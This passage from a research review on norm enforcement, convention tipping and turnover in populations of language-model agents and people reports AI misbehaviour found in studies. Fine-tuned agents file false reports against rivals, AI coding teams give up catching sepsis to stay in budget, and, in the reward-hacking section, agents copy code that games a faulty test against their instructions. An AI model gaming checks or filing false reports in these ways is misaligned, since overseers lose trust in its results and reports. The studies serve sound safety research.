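In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents often filed false reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the settings differ because removing a heavy fisher protects an agent's own catch, whereas in the other settings an agent gains from removing any rival, innocent or not. But when a prompt told the bad agents in the fishing setting to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports that most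 agents were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other ways of handling reports. In the table, a score of 1 means the method was no better than chance at removing bad agents rather than good ones, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
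|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weigh reports by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| The same, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The first three columns of scores are for fine-tuned bad agents. Removing false reporters worked very well against some prompted bad agents, with scores of up to 6.83, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes.

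In the reputation methods, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty)

so a newcomer starts at 2/3. The system checks a target once the reputations of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3. In the simpler version, the penalty is *f*. An agent with ten valid and ten false reports then has a reputation of 0.52 and keeps much of its influence. In the escalating version, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), which brings the same agent down to 0.07. The system never removes an agent for a false report, but gradually stops listening to it.

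Changing the number of agents (from 16 to 64 in the marketing and chatbot settings, and from 4 to 20 in the fishing setting) had no clear effect on how often bad agents filed false reports. Ye and Steinhardt always made half the agents bad, so it remains unknown how well these methods would work with only a few bad agents or a large majority of them. The better methods also depend on a central system with a model that checks reports, so they aren't purely enforcement by peers.

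### Altruistic and selfish starting points

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of altruistic and selfish agents. Ten agents fished from a shared lake, could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and voted each round on a rule for the group. All, half or none of them started out altruistic, and the rest started out selfish. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapsed or any agent starved, so an altruistic group could fail by fishing too little.

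Gupta and colleagues first used simple agents with fixed rules. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster. Altruistic groups lasted longest when fish reproduced slowly, and mixed groups did best when fish reproduced quickly.

With language models, the choice of model mattered more than the mix. When fish reproduced quickly, the model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted and the mix only 2%. When fish reproduced slowly, they explained 6% and 2%, and their interaction explained another 11%. There, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever the mix. These models are now old, and each combination had only ten runs.

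The language-model experiments also don't isolate the effect of punishment. Gupta and colleagues removed voting and learning from successful peers, but did not remove punishment. Groups with neither voting nor peer learning lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Selfish groups that could vote but not learn from their peers lasted 38 rounds. Imitation may be risky in a selfish group because agents copy whoever has just caught the most fish.

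### When safety is nobody's job in particular

A group can also fail to enforce a standard even when its members have nothing to gain from neglecting it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, they had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The budget therefore covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis.

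Teams tended to sacrifice safety more than single agents. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 points lower for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part of the program, so teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice harm and try to fix it. The next table compares other arrangements with the basic team, showing how much larger a share of sepsis cases they caught, in percentage points averaged across models. The last column shows the difference that remains after accounting for those three behaviors.

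| Arrangement | Gain | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work. Combining a lead with a written specification worked most reliably on both tasks.

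The evidence that a lead helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. A language model with access to each run's outcome identified the three behaviors from transcripts. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but the outcomes may still have influenced those judgments. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The result resembles a second-order free-rider problem, because when any of eight agents could make a check, possibly none will. It isn't strictly one, because these teams shared a goal and didn't use sanctions. The coders were following instructions to do their own part, not avoiding the work of enforcement.

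### Reliable enforcement and frequent enforcement

For punishment to deter violations, it has to fall more often on those who break the norm than on those who follow it. A self-interested agent complies if

(*v* − *c*) × penalty > gain from breaking the norm

where *v* is the chance that a violator gets punished and *c* is the chance that a compliant agent does. Suppose the penalty is 10 points and breaking the norm gains 3. If agents punish half of all violators and 40% of those who comply, the expected difference is only 1 point, and breaking the norm pays. If they punish 35% of violators and nobody else, the difference is 3.5 points and complying pays, with far fewer punishments.

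Rivals who each gain by removing any competitor will punish often, but adding more of them raises *c* as well as *v*. Enforcement is more reliable when members agree on what counts as a violation, when they gain little from punishing the innocent, and when enough of them are willing to punish that a few can drop out. Even then, the norm may be useless. In a team with a shared goal, one member with the authority to act may do better than eight who are all responsible, but the team then depends heavily on that member's judgment.

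## How many committed agents does it take to change a convention?

Designers can use committed agents, which never change their convention, to steer a population that hasn't yet settled on a convention or to overturn one that is already established. Steering usually takes fewer committed agents, because the other agents have no established habit to return to.

### Steering an undecided population

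Early work on committed agents, which researchers called fixed-strategy or non-learning agents, used simple learners. Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, proposed a model in which agents learn by repeatedly playing the same game with other members of their society. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, put learners on a grid where they mostly met nearby agents, and added some players that never learned. According to Marchant and Griffiths (2017), in *Limited Observations and Local Information in Convention Emergence*, fixed-strategy agents make a convention form faster and give a designer some control over which one forms. This is useful in peer-to-peer networks and other systems whose agents belong to different owners, because nobody can impose a rule on them all.

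A rough calculation shows why a few can be enough. Suppose two options are equally good and each ordinary agent's first choice is a coin toss. By chance alone, one option typically starts out ahead by about √N agents in a population of N. Committed agents only have to outweigh this chance lead:

| Population | Committed agents needed for a 95% chance of an early lead | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
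| 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 163 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,644 | 0.16% |

An early lead tends to grow, and committed agents keep adding to it, so fewer committed agents might be enough. But the calculation assumes that the other agents have no preference of their own. Populations of language models often have one, and committed agents that promote the less favored option would have to overcome it.

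*The Impact of Social Placement of Non-Learning Agents on Convention Emergence*, by Griffiths and Anand, found that the position of fixed-strategy agents in a network also affects which convention emerges. Separate communities can have separate conventions. In *The Effects of Fixed-Strategy Agents on Local Convention Emergence in Multi-agent Systems*, a few fixed-strategy agents were enough to get a community to adopt their convention, though adding more generally made the convention form faster.

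### How a minority overturns a convention

The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that can overturn an existing convention. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, worked it out for the naming game with two words. All ordinary agents start with only the old word, and the committed agents always say the new one. Under the game's usual rules, an ordinary agent that hears the new word holds both words until its next successful interaction, which determines which one it keeps. Until then, it sometimes says the new word itself.

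At first, almost every partner still uses the old word. If 5% of the population is committed, an agent that holds both words goes back to the old one about 95% of the time. Each agent that keeps the new word makes it slightly more common, which helps the next agent keep it too. Whether this process takes off depends on the size of the minority. Solving the equations of Xie and colleagues for a very large population gives these long-run outcomes:

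| Committed agents | Agents with only the old word | Agents with both | Ordinary agents with only the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 6% | 1% |
| Just under 9.8% | 65% | 16% | 10% |
| Over 9.8% | 0% | 0% | All |

The old convention disappears abruptly once the committed minority passes the threshold. When the minority is just below that threshold, about two thirds of the population still uses only the old convention.

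In a finite population, a committed minority below the threshold can also change the convention through a long run of luck. But the average wait grows exponentially with population size, so this practically never happens in a large population. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of population size.

Committed agents may not have to stay for the change to last. In this game, once every ordinary agent holds only the new word, the old one does not return, even if the committed agents leave. Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues studied such temporary interventions in *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*.

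### Why the threshold was higher for people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested critical mass with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. The groups played a face-naming game like the one in Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment, and players could gain or lose $0.10 in each round. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates working for the researchers all began entering a different one. The other players couldn't tell who the confederates were.

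In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other players were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

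This threshold is well above Xie and colleagues' 10% because people gave up the old name less readily than agents in the naming game, who can start using a new word after hearing it once. Centola and colleagues kept the rest of that model but had agents choose the word they had heard most often in their last 12 or so encounters. This rule predicted about 80% of the participants' choices. An agent that remembers 12 encounters switches only if it heard the new word in at least seven of them. The chance of this at any given moment is about 1 in 20,000 if 10% of its partners use the new word, and about 1 in 70 if 25% do. The 1 in 70 chance is high enough for conversions to build on one another.

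With this rule, the model's threshold settles at 24.2% in large populations. It rises to about 40% when agents remember 100 encounters, and falls below 10% when they like the new convention twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues therefore don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. Ten short games also can't locate the threshold precisely, even for this one task.

### Language models resist some changes more than others

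Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter and then introduced agents that always played another. The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (1 of 48 agents) to 67% for Llama 2 70B (16 of 24). These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters and the Llama 2 agents remembered five.

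It also took more committed agents to overturn agreement on the stronger letter, the one that collective bias favors, than on the weaker one. Agents that had settled on the weaker letter tried the other letter more often, and in Llama 3.1 populations this was enough to switch the whole population to the stronger letter without any committed agents.

Bin Tareaf tested small open-weight models with minorities of 10% to 40%. Two models switched conventions at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while two others kept their convention at every size tested. Bin Tareaf notes that none of the seven thresholds falls in the human range of 21% to 25%. But the reported values are all multiples of 10%, which is coarse for comparison with a four-point range.

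The critical mass can also depend on which convention is replacing which. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured it for every pair among eight emotion words. In populations running a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, no committed group of any size could bring about the change in one direction.

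These differences can create indirect routes. Suppose a direct change from A to B requires 60% of the population to be committed, but changing from A to C requires 15% and from C to B requires 20%. A committed group of 20% could then succeed in two stages by promoting C first. Flint and colleagues found routes like this in every model's results, and some allowed a change that was otherwise impossible. However, fewer than 10% of two-stage routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. The simulations also removed each defeated word, so the population could not return to it.

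### Where committed agents are and whether they move

Committed agents have more influence if they take part in more interactions. Passaro and colleagues placed them in different parts of networks of 10,000 simulated language-model agents. The table gives the median critical mass across models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Position of committed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
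|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Worst-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The three medians for the network with hubs correspond to about the same number of interactions. The study's figures on links imply that the best-connected 3% of agents take part in roughly as many interactions as a random 16% or the worst-connected 35%. The committed agents' share of interactions may therefore be a better guide for designers than their share of the population.

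Individual cases varied widely around the medians. With committed agents in the hubs, the mean was 9%, three times the median, so some conventions were much harder to overturn. In 15 cases, all with Llama, the old convention collapsed with no committed agents. In seven others, with committed agents in the worst-connected positions, it collapsed only if the whole population was committed.

Passaro and colleagues also compared a population where anyone could meet anyone with a network where each agent had four neighbors. Committed agents were in random positions, and cases where the convention collapsed unaided are left out:

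| Model | Stronger word, anyone can meet | Stronger word, four neighbors | Weaker word, anyone can meet | Weaker word, four neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations, a convention that looks secure when any agent can meet any other is easier to overturn on a sparse network. But in Llama populations, the stronger word is harder to overturn on a sparse network, so a designer can't assume that sparse networks always lower the threshold.

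Whether committed agents move can matter even more than where they are placed. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents that adopt whichever of two conventions is more common among their neighbors and keep their current one in a tie. Committed agents that stayed in place had to make up about 25% of the population to change the convention. When they occasionally swapped places with a neighbor, about a tenth as many were enough.

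The tie rule helps explain this, because an agent on a grid with four neighbors and no memory switches only when at least three of them use the new convention. Committed agents that are spread evenly and never move rarely make up three of an agent's neighbors. Committed agents that move sometimes do, and the agents they convert can keep the new convention after they leave. In a square block of four converts, for example, each has two neighbors inside the block and two outside, which is a tie, so all four stay converted.

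Longer memories raised the threshold, as they did in the model of Centola and colleagues, while longer simulations lowered it. Shymanski and colleagues found that in most settings with movement, the new convention eventually reached everyone. In those settings, the size of the minority mainly affected how long the change took, and doubling the minority cut the time to roughly a third. A short test may therefore overestimate the minority needed in a system that runs for months.

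### Copying a cheat from a single example

A behavior can also spread through a population without a critical mass. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents pick up cheating from one another in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code or report that the task was impossible, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the answer the faulty test required.

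Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams that could see one another's earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid then planted cheats to control exactly what each agent saw:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
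|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example accounted for most of the increase in cheating. Luna often cheated even without an example, probably because of a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In a separate test, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

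Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. An agent that sees a cheat may conclude that it is allowed and also learn how to do it, and a rejection corrects only the first.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels on anyone's work. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

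In the naming game, an agent gains from adopting a committed minority's word only if its partners also use it, so it has to meet enough partners who do before switching makes sense. Code that fools a faulty test works even if nobody else cheats, so an agent needs to see the cheat only once, and cheating can spread without a critical mass. Agents that learn to cheat this way can also cheat on new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on another problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

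### Seeding a population with norm-following agents

The tipping experiments support keeping a population honest by adding agents that always follow the rules, but only where agents gain by matching one another. The experiments all began with an established convention, so they don't show how many committed agents it takes to steer language models from the start. A designer would have to test the actual model, network and rival conventions, because a threshold from one combination can be far off for another. Rule-following agents would be most effective in well-connected positions, but so would an attacker's agents.

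Good examples may have little effect when agents gain from breaking the rule regardless of what others do. In Vaid's networks, a quarter of the agents were planted to be honest, but cheating still reached 30% when these agents stayed silent. Their presence may even have increased cheating. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

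Warnings worked better, and cheating reached only 12% when the honest agents in the networks posted messages saying that the test was faulty. In smaller teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. However, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat had already been accepted when they saw the warning. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating, but a note above an honest agent's code in the shared record had almost no effect.

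Vaid didn't vary the share of honest agents in the networks or run a network without any. A designer therefore can't learn from these experiments how many honest agents to add, or whether silent ones help.

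## Do conventions survive when the members of a population are replaced?

A convention that has taken hold can survive after the committed agents who promoted it leave, as long as the agents they converted stay. In 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell tested what happens when the converts leave too.

Jacobs and Campbell used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move by a few centimeters. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) describes a version with groups of three. Two members were confederates who said the light had moved a long way, and the one real participant came to report large movements too. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates with new participants, one at a time, and kept bringing in one new person per generation. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural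 evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that the exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate left. Estimates then tended to return to the level of groups that had never included a confederate.

The exaggeration probably faded because participants could see the light for themselves and gained nothing by agreeing. Suppose the confederates exaggerate by 10 cm, and each newcomer goes 80% of the way from their own impression to the average of the other two members. The first newcomer then exaggerates by 8 cm and the second by 7.2 cm. Once the confederates are gone, the next five exaggerate by 6.1, 5.3, 4.6, 3.9 and 3.4 cm. In 1977, Zucker made the judgment last longer by asking participants to think of the group as an office, which stays the same organization as its staff change.

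Traditions hold up better when they pay. Baum, Richerson and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, had groups of four choose together between red and blue word puzzles, which took about a minute each. A red puzzle earned each member 10 cents. A blue one earned 25 cents, but the group then had to wait before continuing. Every 12 minutes a newcomer took the place of the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. Six groups played with each waiting time:

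| Wait after a blue puzzle | Approximate earnings per generation, all red | Approximate earnings per generation, all blue | What groups chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | Weak preference for blue, with much fluctuation |
| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | Mostly red, with some large shifts |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | Strong preference for red in all six groups by the fourth generation |

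Whether a convention survives also depends on how newcomers learn. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs of people played the game Bach or Stravinsky. When each pair got advice from the previous one, players agreed on the same option for long periods, with brief periods of change in between. When players saw only a record of earlier choices and payoffs, their choices kept fluctuating.

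### Copying errors and the number of teachers

A simple model shows when a convention can survive turnover. Suppose a large population has two possible greetings and everyone uses the first. Members never change their greeting, but they gradually leave and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer watches some randomly chosen members, called its teachers, and picks the greeting that most of them use, except that 10% of the time it picks the other one by mistake.

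When each newcomer learns from one teacher, errors accumulate. After one complete turnover, 90% of members use the first greeting. After a second, 82% do (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and after a third, about 76% do. Newcomers copy a mistaken teacher as readily as a correct one, so the population drifts toward an even split between the two greetings.

With three teachers, a newcomer usually outvotes the mistakes. If 10% of members use the wrong greeting, the chance that at least two of its three teachers do is only 2.8%. The convention then survives, though never perfectly:

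| Teachers per newcomer | Share using the first greeting in the long run | Error rate at which the convention disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Any above zero |
| 3 | 85% | 17% |
| 5 | 89% | 23% |

In this model, the replacement rate affects only the pace of change. If a fifth of the members leave each year instead of all of them, the decline under one teacher takes about five times as long.

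The replacement rate matters more if newcomers need time to learn. Let *r* be the chance that a member leaves in a given month, and *c* the chance that a newcomer would learn the convention in a month if everyone else knew it. When only a share *x* of the population knows it, the newcomer's chance falls to *c* × *x*. The number of members who know the convention is steady when departures balance learning:

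*r* × *x* = *c* × *x* × (1 − *x*), so *x* = 1 − *r*/*c*

Suppose *c* is 10% with one teacher and 30% with three. If 5% of members leave each month, 50% of the population knows the convention with one teacher and 83% with three. If 20% leave each month, the convention dies out with one teacher, but with three, a third of the population still knows it.

*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* contrasts two common experimental designs. In a typical transmission chain, each person learns from one predecessor and never overlaps with later generations. In a typical replacement design, newcomers join a group, learn from several members and can influence them in return. A tradition that fades in a chain might therefore last in a replacement group, even if the error rate is the same.

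### Rare runs of errors

In a small population, enough errors can coincide to replace one convention with another. Suppose a group has ten members, all of whom are replaced each year. Members earn 3 points for matching on option A and 2 for matching on option B. Newcomers know what the previous ten did and choose the best reply, apart from occasional errors. Option A is the better choice if more than 40% of the previous group chose it. Moving the group from B to A therefore takes at least five errors in one year, while moving it from A to B takes at least seven.

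| Chance of an error | Average wait to leave B | Average wait to leave A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 years | 110,000 years |
| 5% | 16,000 years | 12 million years |

The group spends 99.4% of its time on A when errors are common and 99.9% when they are rarer. H. Peyton Young analyzed this kind of process in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). A convention is stochastically stable if the population still follows it for a substantial share of the time however rare errors become. Only A is stochastically stable here. If both options had equal payoffs, both would be stable, and the group would spend half its time on each.

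Stochastic stability describes the very long run. A group that starts on B would probably stay there for centuries even with the higher error rate, so the theory may be of little use for predicting which convention an observer will find.

### Stereotypes that outlast their original basis

In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of replacing members of a population, using neural networks that play a game about work and trade. Some agents succeed 75% of the time at chopping wood but only 25% of the time at mining stone. Others have the opposite skills, and a third type specializes in building houses. An agent can sell two units of wood or stone for 1 point, but only if a separate network, called the market, correctly predicts which one it is selling. The market earns a point for a completed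 sale and loses one for a wrong prediction. It sees a 16-digit code that identifies the agent, but not what the agent is carrying.

The researchers ran three simulation studies, with populations of 30, 100, 300 and 600 agents in the first two.

In the first study, the codes were unrelated to skill, so the market had to learn about each agent separately. This took longer in larger populations, but the market's predictions eventually matched agents' skills 95% of the time.

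In the second study, three digits of the code served as a group label. In a group known for mining, half the agents were miners, a quarter were choppers and a quarter were builders. The market learned the label first, although it could still have learned every agent's skill. It began to predict stone from the whole group, and the choppers adapted. Compared with the first study, the share of gathering effort that agents with the less common skill in their group spent on what they were good at fell by 21 percentage points, and the corresponding drop for sales was 11 points.

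A rough calculation shows why an agent would sell the resource it is worse at collecting. A chopper needs about 2.7 attempts to get two units of wood and 8 to get two units of stone. If the chopper doesn't build houses and a failed sale wastes only a turn, it earns a point faster by selling stone once the market expects wood from it less than about 15% of the time. Selling stone also gives the market more evidence that the chopper's group sells stone.

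The problem grew with population size. With 30 agents, the market usually predicted the less common skill correctly. With 600, it almost always relied on the label. Individual skills take longer to learn in a larger population, while a label is equally easy to learn in a population of any size.

In the third study, Gelpí and colleagues replaced the agents in stages, 20% at a time, with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their labels. Each group now had as many choppers as miners, so the stereotype no longer had any basis in skill. Yet behavior became more stereotyped. Agents who fitted the stereotype acted on their skills more often than those who didn't, and this gap widened by at least 21 percentage points between the first and last replacements. The researchers then replaced the market too, and the new one learned the same stereotypes from the agents.

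| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label predict skill? | No | Yes | Not after turnover |
| Does the market rely on the label? | No | Yes, especially in large populations | Yes, increasingly |
| Average reward | Highest | Slightly lower | Clearly lower |

The newcomers arrived in a market that already expected certain behavior from them, and they earned more by meeting those expectations. As with the bargaining conventions that disadvantage minorities, no agent needed to be prejudiced for the stereotype to persist. But the agents and the market were never all new at once. The market and most of the agents were still there when the first newcomers arrived, and the agents already followed the stereotype when the new market arrived. The experiment therefore shows that a convention can survive complete but staggered turnover. If the agents and the market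 had all been replaced together, the newcomers would have had no way to learn the stereotype.

### People in the same market

Gelpí and colleagues also recruited 447 people to play either an agent or the market. After exclusions, they analyzed data from 210 people who played agents and 213 who played the market. Each person played with behavior recorded in one run of the third study, either before any replacements, after two, or after all five.

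People each played an agent for 200 turns and were good at gathering either wood or stone and bad at gathering the other. When the market mostly expected the resource they were bad at gathering, their odds of selling the one they were good at were 0.09 times the odds for other players. The difference grew as they played.

Those who played the market made 150 predictions about colored aliens with individual name tags. The odds that a prediction matched an alien's skill were about seven times as high when the alien fitted its color group's stereotype. Players also tended to believe that the groups really differed in skill. They stereotyped about as much whatever their scores on two questionnaires, one about accepting social hierarchy and the other about justifying existing systems.

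People who scored higher on a third questionnaire, about social justice, distinguished less between aliens that fitted the stereotype and those that didn't. They made more mistakes about the aliens that fitted and were no more accurate about the rest.

These results support each half of the feedback loop, in which people adapt to what others expect of them and form expectations from behavior that earlier expectations produced. They don't show the complete loop in a human population, because the participants never affected one another and no participant replaced another.

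### From advice to prohibition

Turnover can also change what a rule means. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) asked Americans to read about an island that is home to two groups of creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. In one of five scenarios, purple berries are poisonous to Glerks. Each person imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. They also rated statements about the berries from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). People in the next generation read one randomly chosen message instead of the original text, then wrote their own. Each scenario had four generations of 90 people.

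People increasingly left the reason out of their messages. "Don't eat the purple berries because they are poisonous" became "Don't eat the purple berries," which is shorter and keeps a child just as safe. Readers who saw only the shorter message couldn't tell whether it was advice or a rule, and many took it as a rule. Across the five scenarios, average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had only read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks get punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

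Partington and colleagues then changed the starting text in several ways:

- When Glerks merely found the berries "icky," later generations came to think of eating them as forbidden and even unsafe. The average rating for unsafe rose from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth.
- When the berries were unsafe only for Hibbles, Glerk parents gradually began to forbid their own children to eat them. By the fourth generation, 44% of messages contained this ban without a reason.
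- When the text already said that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries, the ban survived, but people began to add reasons. The share of messages with only the ban fell from 91% to 63%, and people increasingly believed that the berries were unsafe.

The third result suggests that people can keep a norm going without knowing where it came from, and may invent a justification for it. But the study covered only four generations, and the exaggerated judgments in the 1961 experiment lasted at least that long. The participants also never saw anyone break the rule or punish anyone, so the study shows how a belief in a prohibition can arise but not whether a group would enforce it.

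### What newcomers can learn from a few examples

Conventions survive turnover better when they are easier to learn from a few examples. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues used this to improve artificial languages in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019). Their neural networks invented a language to solve a task together, and the researchers periodically replaced some of the networks with untrained ones. The resulting languages were better at describing unfamiliar combinations of properties.

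Suppose agents need to describe objects that come in ten colors and ten shapes. A language with a separate word for every object has 100 words, and a newcomer can't guess the ones it hasn't heard. A language with ten color words and ten shape words has only 20, and a newcomer that knows them can describe all 100 objects. When members are replaced often, agents pass on the second language more reliably.

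The stereotypes in the market may have had a similar advantage, because a few group labels are much easier to learn than hundreds of individual skills. The easily learned pattern was useful in the artificial languages, but in the market it led agents to do work they were bad at. Turnover therefore seems to favor patterns that are easy to learn, whether or not they help the group.

Newcomers can also learn faster if they assume from the start that most others follow a common set of rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that make this assumption. A newcomer doesn't know what the rules are, but infers them from what others do and avoid.

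In an example with invented numbers, a newcomer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a certain berry is forbidden. If it is, agents pass it up 95% of the time; if it isn't, they do so 50% of the time. Each time the newcomer sees an agent pass up the berry, it multiplies the odds that the berry is forbidden by 1.9 (0.95/0.5). Five such observations raise its estimate to 73%, and ten raise it to 99%. Seeing one agent eat the berry after those ten lowers the estimate only to 87%. The newcomer assumes that all agents share the same rule, so it can combine observations of many agents even if it sees each of them only once.

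Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that agents of this kind could pass their rules on to new entrants, and that groups that started with different beliefs could converge on common rules. The same assumption could mislead a newcomer when agents behave alike for another reason, such as a shared taste in berries.

Neural networks can copy an arbitrary choice without reasoning about rules. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent that watched an expert follow one of two equally good routes. In 1,000 trials, every route the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The test covered only one teacher and one learner, so it doesn't show what would happen over many generations.

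### Changes without turnover

A convention can also collapse when no members are replaced. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 populations switched letters on their own. A researcher who saw such a switch in a population with turnover might wrongly attribute it to the newcomers. The researcher could check by running the same population again with a fixed membership.

The direction of change also suggests that random copying errors weren't the cause. Errors that are equally likely in either direction would weaken both conventions equally, but the Llama populations moved only from the weaker letter to the stronger one, and this didn't require a rare run of errors.

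The naming-game experiments with language models kept the same agents throughout. Replacing an agent with another copy of the same model would only mean clearing the record in its prompt. With two letters to choose from, about half the newcomers would guess the established letter on their first try, and most of the others would probably switch to it after their first failure. An established convention should therefore survive fairly high turnover, although every wrong guess would also add a failure to another agent's record. A convention on the weaker letter would be more at risk, since newcomers have no history of success with it. An experiment could easily test these predictions.

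In an older study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes did replace language-model agents, but in a game about generosity. They kept the highest earners in each generation and gave their strategies to the newcomers. Cooperation developed very differently depending on the model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Because only high earners passed on their strategies, the results reflect selection as well as turnover.

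Replacing agents with a different model would be a harder test than clearing their records, because the newcomers would also bring different habits. They could tend to abandon a convention that the original model tends to keep.

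## What happens when agents trained on different conventions meet?

Newcomers can also arrive as a group with its own convention. Suppose 50 agents have learned to keep left and another 50 have learned to keep right. Within each group, every encounter succeeds. If the two groups mix and pair up at random, an agent has a 49.5% chance (49/99) of meeting a member of its own group, so about half of all encounters end in a collision. The agents are as skilled as before, but they now meet partners who follow the other convention.

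### Why training scores hide the problem

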